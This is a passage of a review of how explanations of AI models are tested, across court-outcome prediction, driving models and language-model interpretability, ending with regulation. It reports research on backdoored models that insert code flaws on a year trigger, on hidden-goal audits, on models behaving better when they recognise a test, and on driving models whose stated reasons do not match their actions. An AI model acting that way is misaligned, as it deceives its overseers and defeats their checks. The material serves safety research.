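Other legal models use the text of a case to predict how the court will rule. Researchers usually test explanations of these predictions by asking lawyers to mark the passages that matter and comparing them with the passages the explanation identifies as most influential. This measures plausibility, as does comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines.

A model can predict judgments well from text that has no legal bearing on them. Suppose a supreme court hears equal numbers of appeals from two lower courts, and rejects 80% of those from the first and 40% of those from the second. A model that reads only the lower court's name can predict rejection for the first and success for the second, and be right 70% of the time. Always predicting rejection would be right 60% of the time. The name is a shortcut, since an appeal should succeed or fail on its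 merits. The wording of the facts can be another, because courts often summarize the facts as part of the judgment, and the details they choose may hint at the result.

In 2021, Vijit Malik and colleagues published a collection of about 35,000 cases from the Supreme Court of India, including a small set in which legal experts had marked the passages that explained the decision. Their best model predicted 78% of outcomes correctly, against 94% for the experts. To find the passages that mattered most to the model, they removed parts of the text and measured how the prediction changed. These passages differed substantially from the ones the experts had marked. The mismatch could be due to either the model or the explanation method.

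Santosh and colleagues went further in a 2022 study of the European Court of Human Rights. With a legal expert, they identified information that predicted the outcome but was legally irrelevant, and trained their models not to rely on it. The passages that influenced the new models agreed more closely with the expert's selections. This improvement is more convincing than the one in the insulin study, because the researchers changed the model and not just its explanations. Agreement is still only indirect evidence of sound legal reasoning, because a model can attend to the right paragraph and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

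A 2024 study of Swiss judgments, also led by Santosh, used both kinds of test. Legal experts marked passages for and against the outcome in 108 cases in German, French and Italian, and the models that predicted best did not always agree best with the experts. The researchers also inserted the names of different lower courts into the same case and measured how much the prediction changed. This second test is more informative for a court worried about shortcuts, because it examines the model directly and its result doesn't depend on the choice of explanation method or on whether lawyers agree about which passages are important.

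None of these comparisons tests whether the explanations are useful. Seeing the influential passages might help a lawyer decide whether to appeal, or it might make the lawyer too confident in a prediction based on the name of a court.

Large language models can write a full legal argument for their answer, so a lawyer's approval is an even less reliable test of faithfulness for them. A better test, based on the Swiss method, is to change the name of the lower court, keep the rest of the case the same, and ask the model again. If the outcome often changes but the written reasons never mention the court, the reasons omit something that affected the answer. The researcher should also change the facts given as decisive in the reasons. If the stated reason an appeal fails is that the applicant missed a deadline, moving the filing date to before the deadline should change either the outcome or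 the reasons.

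## Automated driving: explanations tested on recorded and simulated scenes

Researchers can alter a road scene and rerun the model more easily than they can alter a patient. They can erase a parked truck from the camera images, or rewrite the model's stated reason for turning, and check whether the planned path changes. Driving research has therefore produced some unusually direct tests of whether explanations are faithful to the model. Most of these tests use recordings, though, so the car never acts on its plan.

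### What the explanation is for

People want explanations of automated driving for at least four purposes, and each needs its own test.

| Purpose | What the user needs to learn | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | What made the car plan a bad maneuver | Whether engineers find planted faults more often or faster |
| Crash investigation | What change would have prevented the crash | Whether the crash still happens in a rerun without the stated cause |
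| Reassuring a passenger | Whether the car can handle the situation | Whether passengers trust good driving more than bad driving |
| Prompting a takeover | What the driver must do now | How quickly and safely drivers take over with and without the explanation |

An explanation for an engineer has to be faithful, but it can take an hour to study. A rough but correct warning may be enough for a driver who has a few seconds to take the wheel.

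*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 84 papers found through searches in September 2023. It includes only papers whose main domain was driving and whose motivation included a need for safer or more trustworthy technology. Nearly all of them used driving data, from sources such as nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore, or the CARLA simulator. In this respect the field resembles medical imaging more than general machine learning.

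Tests with people were rare. The review's tables list seven papers with a user study, about 8% of the total, and its text mentions a human evaluation in at least one more. Some methods don't need a user study. Researchers can test a program that checks planned paths for danger by counting the collisions it prevents. But researchers who claim their method will increase passengers' trust have to test that by asking passengers. Kuznietsov and colleagues complain that very few papers on readable models included such a test, "leaving many of the motivating claims of these works unaddressed".

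The tables list evaluations on recordings, simulations and prepared scenarios, but none in crash investigations or commercial fleets. This is unsurprising for papers that introduce new methods, and the tables don't show whether investigators or fleet operators rely on any of those methods.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, the model plans a path from recorded scenes, and the tester compares the plan with what the human driver did. The plan has no effect on the next scene. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, usually in a simulator, so the plan affects the scenes the model receives next.

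An open-loop test puts the car back on the human driver's path before every new plan, so a model can score well even if its errors would take the car out of its lane. Suppose a model always steers one degree too far to the left at 10 meters per second. Over the next three seconds, its planned positions are on average 0.31 meters from the human driver's. That would be an excellent score. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of error for 13 models, and the best averaged 0.68 meters. In a closed loop, if nothing corrects the error, a car with 0.85 meters to spare on each side leaves its lane after about five seconds.

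AD-MLP is a driving model that plans from the car's own past motion and doesn't use cameras. It did well on the nuScenes recordings, where most driving is simple and a car usually continues as it was going. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested it in a simulator with more varied traffic, and it drove worst of the models compared. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that when models with cameras also received the car's speed, acceleration and heading, those numbers dominated their plans on nuScenes. An explanation that attributed such a model's plan to a pedestrian would probably be wrong, even if it looked sensible.

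The choice of recordings was part of the problem, since AD-MLP also had the largest open-loop error on DriveE2E's harder scenes and better recordings would have exposed it. Better metrics also help. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between an open-loop score that includes safety and progress and a closed-loop driving score. With only eight methods, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.5. Some methods also ranked differently on the two scores, because very cautious driving did well in the open-loop test but ran out of time in the simulator.

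*LaWanle* (2026) avoids the closed-loop benchmarks built in CARLA because a model can overfit to the simulator's game-like images and small number of scripted scenes.

Recorded scenes limit what an explanation can be tested on because they contain only situations that a human driver got into. An engineer investigating a crash also needs to know how the model behaves after its own mistakes have put the car in a strange position. Rerunning a recorded scene with a truck removed can show that the model would have planned a different path. Testing whether the car would have avoided the crash requires a closed loop, in which the model's decisions move the car and the other cars react.

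### Heatmaps and game-playing agents

The best early example of testing an explanation by changing the scene comes from video games. An agent that plays a game resembles a driving system in that it chooses actions from images and each action affects what it sees next. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about such agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with a further experiment to check it.

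Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind. One came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. A saliency map may highlight the tunnel, which could mean the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighted area should follow the tunnel when it moves. They moved the tunnel sideways, and also mirrored the ball and paddle along with the bricks, but the highlighted area did not reliably follow.

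The second game was Amidar, in which the player travels along passages and avoids enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score, so the agent might have been using it to track its place in a familiar sequence. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, set it to random numbers or kept resetting it to zero. These changes reduced the agent's success by different amounts, but the score stayed about as highlighted as before, so the maps correctly showed that the score mattered but not how the agent used it. In the third test, enemies near the player seemed brighter on the map, but measurements found almost no relationship between brightness and distance.

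The maps may have been faithful in all three cases. An agent could have learned something that depends on where the tunnel is, and the error would then be in people's description of it as "aims at tunnels". Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and experiments to test them. They studied one type of agent in two simple games, so their results can't show how often heatmaps mislead people about cars. Their method works well for driving, though, because researchers can also move one object in a driving simulator and leave everything else unchanged.

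### Driving answers without images

Newer driving research often uses vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers of 12 such models depend on what the cameras show. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 question-answer pairs about driving scenes. The models received clear images, images degraded in 15 ways (such as fog, a broken camera or motion blur), or all-black images. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how a nearby car or person was moving.

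| Model | Clear images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

Random guessing would score about 33%, and people who saw the clear images scored 93.3%. Four of the seven models did about as well without a picture as with one. They could often guess the answer because the question named the camera and gave the object's position in the image, and because most traffic goes straight ahead. The other three models scored much lower without a picture. Two of them fell below random guessing, perhaps because they often declined to answer, which is the right response to a black image.

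The written answers are more worrying for anyone who relies on explanations, because GPT-4o wrote convincing plans for roads it had no picture of. Another language model, GPT-3.5, graded GPT-4o's advice on what the car should do at 75.75 points out of 100 with clear images and 73.21 with black ones. When the question mentioned the fault, for example that the scene was dark, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by about 13 points. Xie and colleagues found that models became less certain when told about a fault, but rarely mentioned one unprompted.

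The choice of questions may exaggerate the result. Xie and colleagues favored questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, to ensure that a single image contained enough information, but this could also have favored questions that are easy to guess. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may use images better. None of the tested models was steering a car, so DriveBench tests whether explanations depend on the scene, not whether they reflect a driving decision.

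### Whether stated reasons affect the path

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, writes a short piece of reasoning such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and then outputs a trajectory, the positions it plans for the car over the next few seconds. There are two reasons to doubt that the trajectory is based on the written reasoning.

A driving model's written explanation may not give the real reason for a maneuver, because of either the model's design or its training data. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a review of driving models that reason in text, notes that some models produce the text and the trajectory from the same image features, and the trajectory does not depend on the text. This design avoids writing out long reasoning before every action, which would be too slow. For *XCoT-VLA* (2026), researchers asked vision-language models for the reason that best fit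 a recorded maneuver. A model trained on such maneuvers and reasons learns to write good justifications of what drivers did, which may differ from the drivers' actual reasons.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by editing each model's own reasoning and having it plan again from the edited text and the same images. For example, they changed "nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to its opposite. They also tried a paraphrase and subtracted its effect, since any change of wording can shift the output a little. For comparison, they measured how far the trajectory moved when the cameras went blank.

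The table gives the average movement of the trajectory in meters. DriveLM uses scenes from nuScenes, and PhysicalAI-AV is a newer collection of real driving events.

| Model and data | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
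| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. The meaning of the text did affect Alpamayo-1.5, but only about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras.

Manalu and colleagues describe this as weak coupling, though blank cameras are a demanding standard of comparison. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory by 2.1 meters on average. That average mixes edits such as changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", which should move a car by a meter or two, with changes from stopping to driving on, for which 2.1 meters would be far too little.

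The researchers also checked whether the unedited text matched the trajectory. When AutoVLA's text stated a move to the left or right on DriveLM, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes (93%). For Alpamayo-1.5, this happened in 71 of 155 scenes (46%), no better than chance. AutoVLA's text therefore usually describes the direction correctly, even though it has little influence on the path. Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence but seems to describe the direction badly. Agreement between text and action is therefore poor evidence that the text caused the action, since both could follow from something else, such as the route instruction.

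The figure for Alpamayo-1.5 may underrate the model. On a road that bends left, a car that moves slightly to the right within its lane still ends up to the left of where it was pointing. A test that looks only at the endpoint would count an accurate statement that the car moved right as false. This difficulty arises because the text usually refers to the scene, while the trajectory is a list of coordinates. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which studies how to check reasoning against the trajectory while the car is driving, identifies the problem.

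In another test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object a model had named as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new text never implied that the erased object was still there, which is good evidence that these models' reasoning depends on the images. But the new trajectory did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left, but its trajectory stayed about the same.

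In a broader test, Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in nuScenes scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Accuracy had almost no correlation with the quality of the models' trajectories (r = −0.1). With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated. Clearer evidence comes from individual models such as Alpamayo-1.5, which planned fairly accurate trajectories, with an average error of 1.31 meters, but answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing.

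Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory alternatives in a single scene, and the model's trajectory didn't change at all. This seems to conflict with the 0.64-meter average in the table, but Manalu and colleagues' estimate deserves more weight because it draws on 349 driving events.

Developers are trying to strengthen the connection between a model's reasoning and its actions. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes several training methods that reward a model when the two agree, and monitors that reject a plan when they don't. Training for agreement could produce a model like AutoVLA, whose text matches the direction but has little effect on it. A monitor might still be useful in that case, if mismatches are more common just before bad driving. Researchers can test this in a closed-loop simulator without settling whether the text is faithful.

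### Passengers and drivers

Studies with passengers mostly measure understanding, preference or trust. Molaei (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, reports that people understood a self-driving car's decisions better when they could ask questions and read answers than when they only watched the car. This is useful evidence for that kind of display, but it doesn't show that the answers described what the car's software computed, which passengers can't check.

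*UniDrive* (2026) reports a study in which 25 licensed drivers compared the new system's explanations with those of an older model. The drivers clearly preferred the new explanations for usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. The paper treats this preference as evidence that the explanations are more reliable, but the drivers only picked the better of two texts and made no driving decisions, so the study measured plausibility.

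*What's Happening* (2025) reports that its explanations for passengers raised trust by more than 30% in ordinary surroundings. This increase is good only if the car drives well, since passengers are worse off if fluent explanations make them trust a dangerous car more.

*What Did My Car Say?* (2024) tested how the accuracy of a car's explanations affects people's comfort, willingness to rely on the car and confidence in its driving. Wrong explanations reduced trust even though the car drove without errors. The researchers conclude that people judge a car partly by its explanations. This makes sense if the same process produces the explanations and the driving, since a car that mistakes a cyclist for a sign may also steer badly. But the reasoning tests suggest that text and steering can be only loosely connected. People may then reject a car that drives well, or accept one that drives badly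 but gives convincing explanations. Researchers would have to vary the quality of the driving too to test whether good explanations keep people from noticing bad driving.

Some cars let the driver read or watch a film but can ask her to take control again, and these takeovers need different measurements. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover experiments in general, found that average takeover times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. At 30 meters per second, a highway speed, a car covers about 82 meters in 2.72 seconds. Reading a ten-word explanation at four words per second takes another 2.5 seconds, or 75 meters. A written explanation could therefore do harm unless it is very short or appears before the emergency.

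An explanation could also save time by telling the driver where to look. An experiment could compare a plain alarm with the same alarm plus a spoken "cyclist on the right", and include some cases where the spoken warning is wrong. Reaction time alone would be a poor measure of success, because a driver could grab the wheel quickly and still swerve toward the cyclist.

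## Language models: interpretability research motivated by AI safety

Many researchers who study the inside of language models hope to prevent harm from more advanced AI. A model could behave well in tests and still do something dangerous in use, and its internal activity might reveal the danger when its answers don't. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research published in November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues observe that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption they call "largely untested". Most of the practical tests so far have compared interpretability methods with simpler ones, and the simpler ones have usually performed better.

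### Circuits, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of up to several thousand numbers for each token. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what these numbers represent and how the model computes with them.

A circuit is a set of components inside the model that together produce some behavior. Researchers look for circuits by switching components off, or by swapping in their activity from a different prompt, and measuring how the output changes.

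A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher records the activity for many harmful and harmless prompts and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about whether a request is harmful, but not that the model uses that information.

A probe can find only what the researcher already thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) attracted great interest because they need no labeled examples. An SAE turns the activity x into a much longer list of features z, then tries to rebuild x from it:

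z = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The function σ sets small values to zero. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second keeps most features off, in the hope that each one will stand for a single concept. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used SAEs with about 131,000 features, of which only ten or eleven were active at a time on average. Another language model usually labels each feature by reading texts that activate it. Researchers can turn a feature up while the model writes, which should push the text toward its labeled concept. This is a form of steering, changing a model's internal activity to change its behavior.

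### What the early claims rested on

Much of the early work on circuits used small models and artificial tasks. Barez and colleagues mention circuits for addition and for identifying the recipient in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Such tasks are a sensible start because the right answer is known and the circuit is small enough to check. But Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that many studies still examine only the prediction of the next token, while people use language models to write long answers. A circuit for completing one sentence reveals little about how a model would plan a deception over several pages.

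By mid-2024, researchers were training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models with billions of parameters. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that few studies had rigorously compared SAEs with standard methods, and that most evaluated them with proxy metrics, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructed the model's activations.

Those scores can be good even when the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes a version of the randomization test that had exposed flaws in some saliency maps. In many settings, SAEs scored similarly on trained language models and on ones with random weights, both for accuracy and for how easily their features could be labeled. One likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about the word it has just read, so a feature can respond to one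 specific word without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Recovering features from real models may be easier or harder, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

### Detecting harmful requests

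An interpretability team at Google DeepMind therefore tested whether SAEs could help with a practical task, detecting users who ask a model for something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*. They used Gemma 2 9B, which has about nine billion parameters.

To make the task difficult, the team added jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) to some harmful requests and made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The training data had 4,046 prompts. Another 3,850 prompts came from other collections and included jailbreaks and ways of making requests innocent that were absent from training.

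The simplest method, a linear probe on the model's activity, was almost perfect, with an area under the curve of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on the new ones. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 features worked well on familiar kinds of prompt but were distinctly worse on new ones. Further training the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

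Smith and colleagues had expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful features to cope better with new data because it would ignore accidental patterns. One reason it didn't is that the SAE loses information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's copy of the activity scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on new ones. On the new prompts, it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one about once in 20 comparisons, compared with once in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. Another possibility is that "harmful intent" mixes too many concepts for a small set of features to capture.

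The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a shortcut in an early version of the data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, which the team noticed when one of the best SAE features for separating the groups turned out to respond to question marks. They fixed the data before the final comparison, which also improved the linear probe that outperformed the SAEs. Finding such flaws may not require an SAE, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar success with simpler methods. It also reports that adding SAEs to a set of standard probes brought no consistent improvement.

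Smith and colleagues cite a more favorable result from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which SAEs had a slight advantage at detecting misuse related to biology. They still gave SAE research a lower priority, because their own result agreed with several other negative ones and because a major advance should have produced clear successes more easily.

The experiment is good evidence against relying on these SAEs to detect harmful requests. It is weaker evidence that looking inside the model is necessary, because the published comparison doesn't include a filter that reads only the text. The probe's area under the curve of 0.999 also doesn't show that it is ready for use. A filter with that score could still wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, that would mean about 100 false alarms for each harmful request.

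### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. One task was to detect whether a text contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The other was to steer the model to include the concept in its answer to an unrelated request.

A language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

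score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency).

An answer that is fluent and follows the request but only hints at the concept scores 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. If any grade is 0, the score is 0, so an answer that only repeats "bridge" scores 0.

| Method | Detection (area under the curve) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking a model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (inexpensive further training) | – | 0.615 |
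| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means takes the model's average activity over texts with the concept and subtracts its average activity over texts without it. This simple method beat SAEs on both tasks. For steering, telling the model to include the concept worked much better than either method.

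The detection scores are harder to interpret. Counting words scored 0.914 without using the model's internals, so much of the task could be done from the text alone. The data may have made this easier, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contained the concept and Gemma itself wrote those that didn't, so a classifier could learn to tell the two models' writing apart. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that counting words exploits statistical quirks of text written by language models. A method that scores 0.94 here may do worse on real conversations.

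The low detection score for SAEs was partly a labeling problem. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose features instead of relying on the published labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The steering score didn't improve.

### Better features, same winner

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found a reason why steering had not improved. A feature that responds to a concept in the text doesn't necessarily make the model write about that concept. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but turning it up had no useful effect, and eventually the model began repeating "school". Another feature promoted the word "hair", and at the right strength it led the model to write a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

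Arad and colleagues scored features by how much each one promoted the expected words and discarded those with low scores. On the larger Gemma model, SAE steering scored 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. LoRA scored about 0.6 and prompting about 1.07.

The new selection method accounts for only part of this gain. In the same experiments, SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 with no filtering, so other differences from AxBench's setup explain the rest. The filtered scores also cover only concepts whose features passed the filter, while the prompting scores cover all 500. If someone needs to steer a particular concept, its feature may have been discarded. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a similar improvement from better selection, from 0.133 to 0.328 on the smaller Gemma model.

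Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For several subjects, steering with the best-matched features worked about as well as LoRA, but prompting worked better than both. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for products.

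*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including newer ones, and measured side effects on mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness, social bias and refusal of harmful requests. On both Gemma models, any method that changed internal activity and expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had greater side effects overall. Some methods did express it more strongly, so they may suit a user who accepts the side effects.

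These later results correct AxBench's estimate of how badly SAEs perform, but prompting still ranks above SAEs. AxBench's main limitation also remains, because most of this research uses Gemma 2, a 2024 family of models far less capable than the ones people worry about. Researchers use Gemma 2 largely because Google has published SAEs for it, much as they came to use the Adult and German Credit datasets for convenience.

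People worried about advanced AI want a way to control a model that ignores or works around its instructions, and AxBench's steering task doesn't test this either. Prompting naturally does well when a cooperative model only has to mention a bridge. The results are a good reason to use prompting for ordinary control, but they can't show which method would work when prompting fails.

### Planted faults and safety assessments

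Researchers can make the tests more relevant by planting a dangerous fault in a model, much as others did with hospital tags on X-rays. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. In follow-up work, linear probes on the model's activity predicted whether the behavior would be triggered, with an area under the curve above 0.99.

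Looking inside the model worked here, and a simple probe was again enough. Anyone who knew the trigger could have searched the prompt for "2024" instead, so the probe is useful only to the extent that it works without knowledge of the trigger. A fault that researchers planted may also be easier to detect than one that develops by accident.

An auditing exercise is harder because the investigators have to discover a hidden goal that researchers trained into a model, without being told what it is. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, recommends this task as a way to measure progress, and Smith and colleagues had listed auditing among the few promising uses of SAEs. The researchers know the correct answer, and the work resembles a real safety investigation. But finding the goal is evidence for interpretability only if investigators who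 just question the model do worse.

Barez and colleagues report on a comparison of this kind in which AI agents were the investigators. An agent can study a model from the outside by writing prompts, reading the answers and deciding what to try next. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave the agents no clear benefit beyond this. The tools included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. The agents may not yet use the tools well, so skilled people might still benefit from them.

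Developers have begun to use internal evidence when they assess their own models. Anthropic's 2025 safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included an analysis of internal activations, and Orgad and colleagues cite it as one of the field's concrete and tested applications. Part of the analysis concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model that notices a test may behave better than it would in use, so a good result is less reassuring. If researchers can suppress this recognition by steering, they can check whether the model's behavior gets worse.

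Steering has an advantage over prompting here that it lacked in AxBench, because telling a model "this is not a test" may make it more suspicious. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used this case to argue for practical work, noting that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. The case is probably the best example here of interpretability doing something useful that ordinary testing can't easily do. However, the work comes from one developer studying its own model, and suppressing one internal signal may change other behavior too, as the tests by Yang and colleagues suggest.

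### How to judge the research

Orgad and colleagues argue that people should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. They call a finding actionable if someone uses it to do something outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have done, such as fixing a model or delaying its release. They ask researchers to name the intended user, carry out the proposed action and compare the result with standard methods such as prompting, so showing that a new steering method beats other steering methods would not be enough.

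Following their proposal would have revealed many of the problems above. Orgad and colleagues also claim that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals people intend) without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is trying to achieve. Even if that is true, it shows only that better methods are needed, not that the current ones are adequate.

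Barez and colleagues are more cautious about what existing methods can establish. If a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, one could still exist in the other 70%, and reporting only "no deception circuit found" could make the developer less careful. Using an SAE adds another gap, because its features describe an imperfect copy of the model's activity. The survey therefore recommends stating how much of the model a team examined and combining internal evidence with tests of behavior. The two papers share several authors, including Fazl Barez, so their agreement isn't independent support.

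Other researchers object to judging the field by its immediate uses. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, David Bau (2025) replied to Nanda's call for practical work, arguing that researchers can't yet know which techniques will lead to useful insights. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories of mechanics and evolution would change the world.

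There is some support within the field for the idea that curiosity-driven research can prove useful. Orgad and colleagues describe how research on induction heads, components that help language models continue patterns in their prompts, influenced the design of Mamba, a later type of model. The original research didn't need to promise that result to be worth doing. But Mamba is an advance in building models, and a discovery that makes AI more capable doesn't necessarily make it safer. Famous successes are also a biased sample, since few people remember the curiosity-driven research that led nowhere.

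The opposing positions partly overlap. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory research has value, and Nanda's team supports curiosity-driven projects as long as researchers eventually check the results on a practical task. Bau's argument is a good reason to fund work whose benefits nobody can yet name. But researchers who already claim that their features will help detect deception could test that claim on a model with a planted deception, and compare the results with those from a linear probe and from a person who just asks the model questions.

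## What regulators now ask of explanations

A rule about explanations can require a company to provide information, to make it understandable, or to prove that it improves decisions. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application. The bank provides information if it sends the applicant all 40 weights in its credit model. It makes the information understandable if it tells the applicant that three missed payments lowered the score most. To prove a benefit, the bank would have to test whether, for example, applicants who get this explanation find more errors in their credit records than applicants who get only the decision.

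Most current rules require only understandable information. Regulators of medical devices and automated cars also ask for proof, but only for the product as a whole, so a product can pass even if its explanation helps nobody.

### Medical devices

In *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its counterparts in Canada and the UK recommend that manufacturers give doctors, patients and hospital administrators information about AI devices, including their purpose, performance, training data and known biases. They also consider it valuable to share a model's logic, meaning how it reached its output, "when this information is available and easily understood". The principles are voluntary, and a manufacturer can follow them without explaining the logic of a black-box model.

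In a more detailed draft from January 2025, the FDA describes the evidence it would like from companies that want to sell an AI device. The labeling should explain what the output means and what any added visualization shows. If users can switch heatmaps on or off, the manufacturer should describe how this might affect users' decisions. Manufacturers should also demonstrate that the intended users "consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret, and apply information" about the device.

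The draft also covers benefit. For devices that help doctors interpret medical images, the main evidence is typically a reader study that compares doctors' performance with and without the device. Such a study can't isolate the effect of adding a heatmap unless it includes an arm in which doctors see the AI's output without the heatmap. It would still reveal a heatmap so misleading that doctors did worse with the device than alone.

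The FDA relies on test data more than on explanations to find shortcuts. It warns that a model can learn to recognize a particular scanner, or the ruler in a photograph of a melanoma. It recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients, keeping those data separate from the training data (for example by using different hospitals), and reporting results for subgroups. A model that depends on one hospital's scanner will often do worse elsewhere, whether or not a heatmap shows why. But if the same shortcut is in the test data, the model can still pass the test.

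The FDA's draft isn't binding. The agency put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026 and doesn't seem to have published it yet.

The UK is at an earlier stage. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a program in which it works with developers to find gaps in the rules. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with four case studies, and the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) recommended improvements in areas including explainability. A second phase ended in March 2026. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* describes explainability as the ability to give a clear account of how and why an AI system reached its output. This description does not require an explanation to improve diagnosis. The agency also held a workshop on explainability with clinicians, companies and academics,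 but neither *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* nor the pilot report is formal policy, so they give manufacturers no new duties.

### Software that avoids review by explaining itself

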